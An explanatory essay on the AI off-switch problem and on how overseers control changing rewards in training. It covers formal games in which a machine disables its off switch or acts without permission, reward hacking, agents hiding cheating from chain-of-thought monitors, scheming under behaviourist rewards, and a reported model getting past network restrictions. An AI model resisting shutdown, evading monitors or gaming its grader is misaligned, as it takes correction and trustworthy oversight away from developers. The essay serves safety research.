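In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduce the shutdown problem to one decision. A machine is considering an action of uncertain value U. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

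Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the machine waits, a faultless person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, with a faultless person, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0],  P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

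The first term, here 7, is the advantage over switching off, and the second, here 3, is the advantage over acting at once. The minimum of the two is above zero whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning shut the machine down 30% of the time regardless of the action's worth, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the machine would do better to act without waiting.

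People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth

0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 5

If the person is wrong 30% of the time, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the machine thinks the action is probably good, it should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

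A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people err less often when more is at stake, and their error rate follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of human error.

Designers can't make a machine safe simply by making it less certain. If the evidence justifies 99% confidence in an action but the designers keep the machine's confidence at 70%, it will wait for the person who errs 20% of the time and earn 7.9 on average instead of 9.8. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this kind of loss grew when the machine had more actions to choose from.

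### Why deference fades

The same calculation gives the machine less reason to defer as it learns:

| Confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

If the machine is 70% confident that its action is beneficial, an attempt by this fallible person to stop it lowers that confidence to 37%, so it expects the action to do harm. If it starts at 99%, the same attempt lowers its confidence only to 96%, and it concludes that the person has probably made a mistake. Four people, whose errors are independent, would have to object before it expected harm.

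Even if the person never makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting shrinks to 0.1, so acting is better if the delay lowers the payoff by more than that. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave object, among other things, that the incentive to wait depends on feedback carrying no penalty. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

If the machine's 99% confidence is justified, ignoring a fallible person is the right choice on average. But if the true probability is 70%, the machine expects 9.8 from acting and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have brought 5. Misjudging the person can also lead the machine to act when it should wait. If it is 70% confident and wrongly thinks a faultless person errs 40% of the time, it will value waiting at 3 instead of 7, and will act because it expects 4 from acting.

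### Errors the machine cannot doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a machine with a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. θ is 1 in half of those cases, so 5% of all cases end in a loss of 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and because no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative.

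Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. It is unsure about θ, but its error is in a part of its reasoning that it doesn't doubt.

Carey then considers a machine with a built-in rule to obey the shutdown command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the command is available, it will. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a machine without the error would then shut down too and do nothing useful. A reward that exactly compensates for shutdown works if avoiding the command leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

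Carey concludes that developers should build a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, and give the rest of the machine a slight incentive to keep it. This requires one simple component to be correct, whereas the off-switch theorem requires a correct prior and reward model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with a strict priority for shutdown commands. The machine uses the value of its tasks only to choose between options that comply equally well with the command, so no task can be valuable enough to outweigh it. The machine would then shut down even if a task's value had the wrong sign, but it could still fail to shut down if it didn't recognise the command.

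### Fully updated deference

A machine that reasons correctly might also resist shutdown because it expects to learn more if it keeps running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to Russell's programme under the name "fully updated deference". The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and someone rushes to switch it off.

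Suppose the machine has narrowed what people want to two theories, and thinks people would achieve 60% of the possible value without it. If it picks a theory at random, or makes half of each product, it expects to achieve only 50%, so letting people switch it off would be better. But staying on and finding out which theory is right would be better still, because it could then achieve 100%. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to question people, but no reason to let them switch it off. And if people want something that neither theory describes, the machine will never consider that possibility.

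Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their game assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could disable the switch and then discover U another way without reducing its payoff, it would get 7 in the first example. That equals the value of waiting for a faultless person and exceeds the 5 from waiting for one who errs 20% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on where else the machine can get information and on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

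Resistance does no harm if the true reward is among those the machine considers and the evidence can identify it, because the machine will end up doing what people want, perhaps better than they could themselves. But people want an off switch in case one of these conditions fails. Mindermann and Armstrong's result about distinguishing people's values from their mistakes suggests that a machine could collect all the available evidence about human behaviour and still become confident in the wrong reward function.

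Russell replied to the blog post with three objections, and Yudkowsky answered the first two:

- Russell said that the difficulty of giving a machine this kind of objective applies to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that designers can program directly. Yudkowsky agreed that developers can train systems to pursue clear goals in environments they fully understand. He said nobody knows how to direct such a system at real paperclips instead of a camera image of them.
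- The post had argued that learning human values only moves the problem up a level, since somebody still has to specify the learning rule. Russell compared this to dismissing a square-root algorithm because it doesn't state the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a learning rule is simpler to specify than all human preferences, but said this doesn't help if the rule is wrong and people need to shut the machine down.
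- Russell maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He described it as starting from a weak prior and converging gradually.

Yudkowsky's argument about shutdown is stronger if the machine can foresee what it will learn and gather the information without people's consent. Russell's picture is more plausible for a machine that gets most of its evidence from people. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction as long as it depended on them, which might be long enough for developers to detect a bad prior.

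### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their example, a machine has code for deleting files, and only the machine can see whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

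| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best joint plan is for the machine to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its interests. If it could tell the user which type of code it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2.

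Giving the user more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the user knows only the first digit, the machine always asks before running code. If the user knows the full version number, the best plan is for the machine to run one type of code without asking. Letting the machine send a few more messages can also make it defer less, although always deferring is optimal again if it can report everything it sees.

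Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They assume the machine knows things the person doesn't. This is realistic for a coding agent, which may have read thousands of files its user has never opened.

Most of these games have only a few possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an assistance game in a setting similar to Minecraft, with about 10^400 possible rewards, and draws on methods developed for game-playing programs. A machine cannot store a separate probability for each of so many rewards, so it has to approximate. Carey warned that such approximations could introduce the kind of errors he described. Even if a machine helped people successfully in such a game, that would not be evidence that it lets them switch it off.

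### Whether language-model training provides the doubt

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against machine-learning models that do not account for uncertainty. This warning applies to standard training of language models on human preferences, because the reward model usually gives each response a single number with no estimate of uncertainty.

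Suppose a response has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −10. A reward model that reports the average gives it a 4, and the policy gets the same update as if the response were certainly worth 4. Replacing the average with a distribution over rewards would not be enough by itself because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves the same way if it uses the average. When each training episode ends after one response, the policy can't learn more before it is scored.

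Developers could provide that opportunity by letting the policy ask first. They would give each simulated user a hidden preference and score the final result by it. In the example, acting immediately would earn 4 on average, while asking a faultless user and following the answer would earn 7, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour asking. The policy would gain nothing by asking a leading question, because the score depends on the hidden preference, not the user's reply. According to the blog post, training by gradient descent has no natural place for moral uncertainty. This procedure is a partial answer, since the policy can learn to ask without anyone programming a probability distribution into it.

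But the policy would learn to defer only as far as deference increased its reward with the simulated users. If those users erred 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 3 and training would favour acting without permission. Developers could instead reward deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising resistance to shutdown could make a model's acceptance of correction stable. This approach doesn't require the model to doubt its objective.

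The off-switch theorem also assumes that the machine wants what is good for the person. A reward-seeking model may be very unsure what its grader rewards, which gives it a reason to learn more about the grader. But it has no reason to accept a user's correction unless it expects the grader to reward it for doing so.

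## How oversight changes when the reward is not fixed

Overseers can't rely on a model's own doubts, so they need some control over its reward. A fixed reward gives them a good deal of control. They can inspect the reward before training, test it on cases its developers held out, and approve it once, because training will use exactly what they approved. If the model later misbehaves, they can rerun an earlier stage of training with the same reward, or trace the behaviour to one part of the reward.

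Suppose a coding model receives a reward of 1 for passing its tests and a bonus of 0.1 for short programs. After training, it leaves out error handling. The developers retrain it without the bonus and the error handling comes back, so the bonus was probably the cause. If the bonus had changed every hundred steps, they would first have to find out which version was in use when the model began leaving out error handling, and they could do that only if someone had saved that version.

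A fixed reward can still be bad, because overseers approve the scoring rule before they see what a policy will write to score highly on it.

### What overseers lose in each arrangement

| Arrangement | What overseers lose | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A check written by designers | Nothing in principle | No replacement needed |
| Learned from human data, then frozen | Inspection by reading, and most of the tracing | Tests built around suspected biases |
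| Learned, then refreshed with new human data | Approval and test results that stay valid | A saved copy, new tests and new approval for each version |
| Computed by the policy | Any view of the later judge before training; clear tracing, since one update changes answers and verdicts together | Saved checkpoints, human labels kept out of training, a separate grader |
| Criteria written or revised by the policy | Inspection and approval of the criteria before training | A log of every criterion and score, and some criteria the policy can't remove |

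Overseers can rerun a stage in all five arrangements if the developers save everything the rerun needs. When the policy is its own judge, the developers need to save the policy itself, because the policy at step 500 also does the judging at that step.

When a rubric is written during training, overseers can't approve it in advance, but they can read it afterwards to see how a report earned its score. The rubric might show, for example, that the report met four criteria and missed the one about citing a clinical trial. A frozen reward model may give the same report 2.1 points, and nobody can say what the points were for.

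### Saved versions of the reward

A rising score can mean better answers or a more generous judge. With saved versions, developers can tell how much each contributed. Let r₀ and r₁ be the old and new rewards, and π₀ and π₁ the old and new policies. Writing r(π) for the average score that reward r gives to policy π, the rise is

r₁(π₁) − r₀(π₀) = [ r₀(π₁) − r₀(π₀) ] + [ r₁(π₁) − r₀(π₁) ]

Suppose the average score rises from 3.0 to 4.5, and the old judge gives the new answers an average of 3.4. The change in answers accounts for 0.4 of the rise, and the change of judge accounts for the other 1.1. That 1.1 gives developers a reason to examine the new judge, but it doesn't prove that the new judge is worse, since that judge may have learned to recognise good work that the old one missed.

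Developers can afford to store copies of the judge as it changes. A judge with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a copy after each of 1,000 updates would take about 140 terabytes. Developers could instead save every fiftieth copy and keep the text of all the verdicts.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its own training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They include the ability to roll back a run, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes another rule, relevant when models grade models. If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to find everything they later used it for, such as generating data or scoring, and undo the effects. No published experiment seems to have measured how much records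 of a model's uses help an investigation.

### Human labels that the policy never trains on

Developers can hold out some human comparisons and measure how often the current reward agrees with them. There is fairly good evidence that this detects problems. In the meta-rewarding experiment, human rankings showed that the judge's early improvement did not last. In the majority-vote runs, checking against true answers revealed the collapse while the reward was still rising.

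A small set of labeled comparisons can detect only large changes in agreement. With 500 comparisons and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall to 78% could easily be chance. The set also has to include recent responses, or it won't detect errors that appear only in new kinds of text. If developers keep choosing the settings that do best on the set, training gradually adapts to it even though the policy never sees a label.

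### A limit on drift between versions

Developers could also reject any new version of the reward that reverses too many of the old version's rankings. If the limit were 3% of a fixed set of pairs, each of the 14 changes between Meta's 15 versions could stay within it, yet the last version could disagree with the first on as many as 42% of the pairs. Comparing each version with the first as well would prevent this, but it would also block large, necessary corrections.

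No one appears to have tested such a limit on rewards. The nearest evidence concerns the KL penalty, which limits drift in the policy, and it gives reason for caution. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with known loopholes and told the models not to use them. The models learned to use the loopholes with or without a KL penalty, but their written reasoning matched their actions only without it. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the reference model's while the reward changed the actions. The comparison rests on two runs, so the cause is uncertain.

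### Computed checks and separate graders

A program that verifies answers doesn't change when the policy does, but it can still have loopholes. In March 2025, OpenAI described training an agent to make all the unit tests in a code repository pass. The agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training environments. The tests didn't detect the hacks, but the researchers found them by using a second model to read the agent's reasoning and actions.

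If the grader has its own weights, updates to the policy can't make the grader more lenient. The clearest evidence of what this separation prevents comes from the self-grading experiments, in which Llama's reward approached 1 while its summaries stayed poor. Separation doesn't remove errors the two models share, and it doesn't guarantee a better judge, since the smaller AutoJ model did only about as well as self-judgement.

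Separate weights are also no protection if the policy can write something that sways the grader, as the Qwen team found.

### A rule for stopping

A stop rule halts training when the reward and an outside check diverge. It would work better by comparing their gains than by waiting for the check to fall while the reward rises. For example, if the reward has risen by one standard deviation since the last evaluation and the outside check by only 0.1 standard deviations, training would stop until somebody had read a sample of the responses. Waiting for a fall would have caught the run in which the model answered 0 to every question, but it would have done little in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where the gold score levelled off without falling much.

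No developer appears to have published a rule of this kind, and the known halts followed incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. On 20 September, a model in training got past the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI has since built a control that stops further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, but the control doesn't determine when a reward has gone wrong.

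### An audit for a hidden objective

The best-known exercise in finding a badly learned objective is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

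Four teams who knew nothing about this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data. They studied its internal activations, tried to provoke odd behaviour and searched the data, and all three identified the model's objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed to identify the objective.

The comparison covers only four teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, which auditors could find by searching. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such description. Still, self-rewarding training generates much of its data during the run. If nobody saves the responses, verdicts and criteria, later auditors can't search them, whatever access the developer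 grants.

Outside auditors are beginning to get access to training. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will first assess the claim that training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. To do this, they will get checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material from their reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it gives assessors less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

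When an objective develops gradually, the timing of an audit also matters. Højmark and colleagues found that the grader gap grew during o3's training, and they recommend auditing checkpoints during a run instead of waiting for the finished model.

### Why OpenAI keeps reasoning away from graders

Models that reason before answering write out a chain of thought, which overseers can read for signs of cheating. OpenAI uses these chains of thought to detect reward hacking in its frontier reasoning models and in agents it deploys internally. Under its September guidelines, automated graders should not see this reasoning (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, The Indian Express, 2026). Otherwise, the model might learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly.

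In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI made a monitor's assessment of the agents' reasoning part of the reward. Moderate training reduced cheating. With more training, the agents kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, so the monitor became much less useful.

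Developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's chain of thought during training. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had exposed the chain of thought to some graders while training recent models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but did not rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the episodes for three of its models.

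The review finds OpenAI's evidence moderately strong and says it removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused. As an example of what the evidence can't rule out, the review describes a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 in every million of all episodes, and gets a lower score only in those. The comparison of graders with and without access to the reasoning was too coarse to detect such a difference, and the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it.

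Even fifteen in a million can amount to many tokens, because frontier training runs are very large. Redwood Research guesses that this run may have used ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed as many as 1% of the affected grader's scores, that would be 1.5 billion tokens. In OpenAI's own experiments, larger amounts of such training did not change the properties it measured, but it did not measure how often a model admits to a misaligned goal.

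Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it, because training on final outputs alone can also change the chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks this may matter more than the accidents in which graders saw the reasoning. A model that learns to give reassuring answers may start to reason in a reassuring way too. The finding that gives OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* its title is somewhat encouraging.

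### The case against rewarding visible behaviour

Byrnes, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on a model's visible actions or on the state of the world. Nearly every reward in the literature is behaviourist, including the score from a reward model that reads the policy's answer. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning that it acts cooperatively while looking for chances to do serious harm undetected.

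He starts from the fact that a penalty for lying is, in practice, a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to break a rule, and overseers would notice 990 of the breaches. Each breach adds 1 to the agent's reward if nobody notices and subtracts 10 if somebody does. An agent that always obeys gets 0. An agent that can tell which ten breaches would go unnoticed, and commits only those, gets 10. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, because the agent never incurs it. Better detection might cut the unnoticed breaches from ten to one, but the agent would still gain 1.

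If the agent can't tell the breaches apart, it loses 9.89 on average from each one, and obeying is best. Overseers could try to keep it from telling them apart by using honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check, but not as a way to change what an agent wants. A prisoner caught escaping several times learns which escapes fail, and will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes also expects very capable systems to recognise honeypots.

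He argues that labelled examples don't help much, because an agent that can fool people can fool a classifier trained on their labels. Training also may not prefer the simple rule "obey" to "obey unless nobody will notice", since game-playing systems already learn exceptions of this kind, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He accepts that AI assistants could improve detection as the policy improves, but he thinks they would still miss something, so the agent would remain disposed to break rules when it safely could.

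Like Byrnes's criticism of Silver and Sutton, this argument concerns future systems that learn mostly by reinforcement. He therefore doesn't think today's chatbots refute it, even though they don't seem to have the goal of copying themselves onto the internet and seizing power. He also admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward.

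In the broken-promise tests, the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. This supports one step of the argument, but not the last step, from a habit of following the grader to plans for taking power. How strongly training favours the exception probably also depends on how often undetected breaches occur. An advantage that appears in one episode in a million may be too small to outweigh habits learned from human text, and nobody has measured how often it would have to appear to do so.

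Letting graders score the chain of thought may not solve this problem, although OpenAI's rule appears to make it worse on this argument, since it limits them to visible behaviour. The policy also writes the chain of thought, so the agent in the example could earn its 10 points by breaking the same ten rules and leaving them out of its reasoning. Byrnes has in mind rewards that depend on what happens inside the network. He thinks human social instincts work this way in a rudimentary form, but he offers no worked-out design for an AI.

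The two positions are therefore compatible. The experiments give good reason to keep the reasoning out of the reward, so that it remains useful as evidence. Byrnes's argument gives a reason to doubt that a model trained this way is trustworthy when nobody is watching. If the reasoning reveals a bad motive and developers keep changing the training until the signs disappear, they are also selecting for reasoning that shows no bad motive, although choosing among a few runs exerts far less pressure than grading millions of responses.

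### What developers have committed to

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI proposes to apply it earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

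Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or resampling from it.

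Several of the measures concern the reward. People and AI agents review the training data, repair environments that reward cheating, and adjust graders to penalise it. None of the accounts mentions separate rules for a grader that changes during a run. The dissent and the veto could cover such a grader, provided reviewers see each new version. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

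The main objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover expects commercial pressure to get weak arguments approved, and the process to make them look respectable. He also objects that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late, though this applies less to OpenAI's guidelines because they cover training. His main objection is hard to answer when the reward changes, because the safety argument has to cover graders that don't exist yet.

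Anthropic relies less on its models' readable reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the company's risk report makes little use of that reasoning, and suggests this is why Anthropic did not make protecting it a top priority.

### What the law requires

No law in force appears to explicitly require documentation of reward functions. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For models with systemic risk, it must also include a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning",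 where applicable.

A developer could reasonably read the Annex as covering the reward, but it doesn't mention versions of the reward. If a model judges its own answers, the developer might satisfy the Annex with one sentence saying that the model optimises its own verdicts under a given prompt, even though those verdicts changed at every training step.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The Act has no provision on rewards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Act, covers the models it deploys externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.
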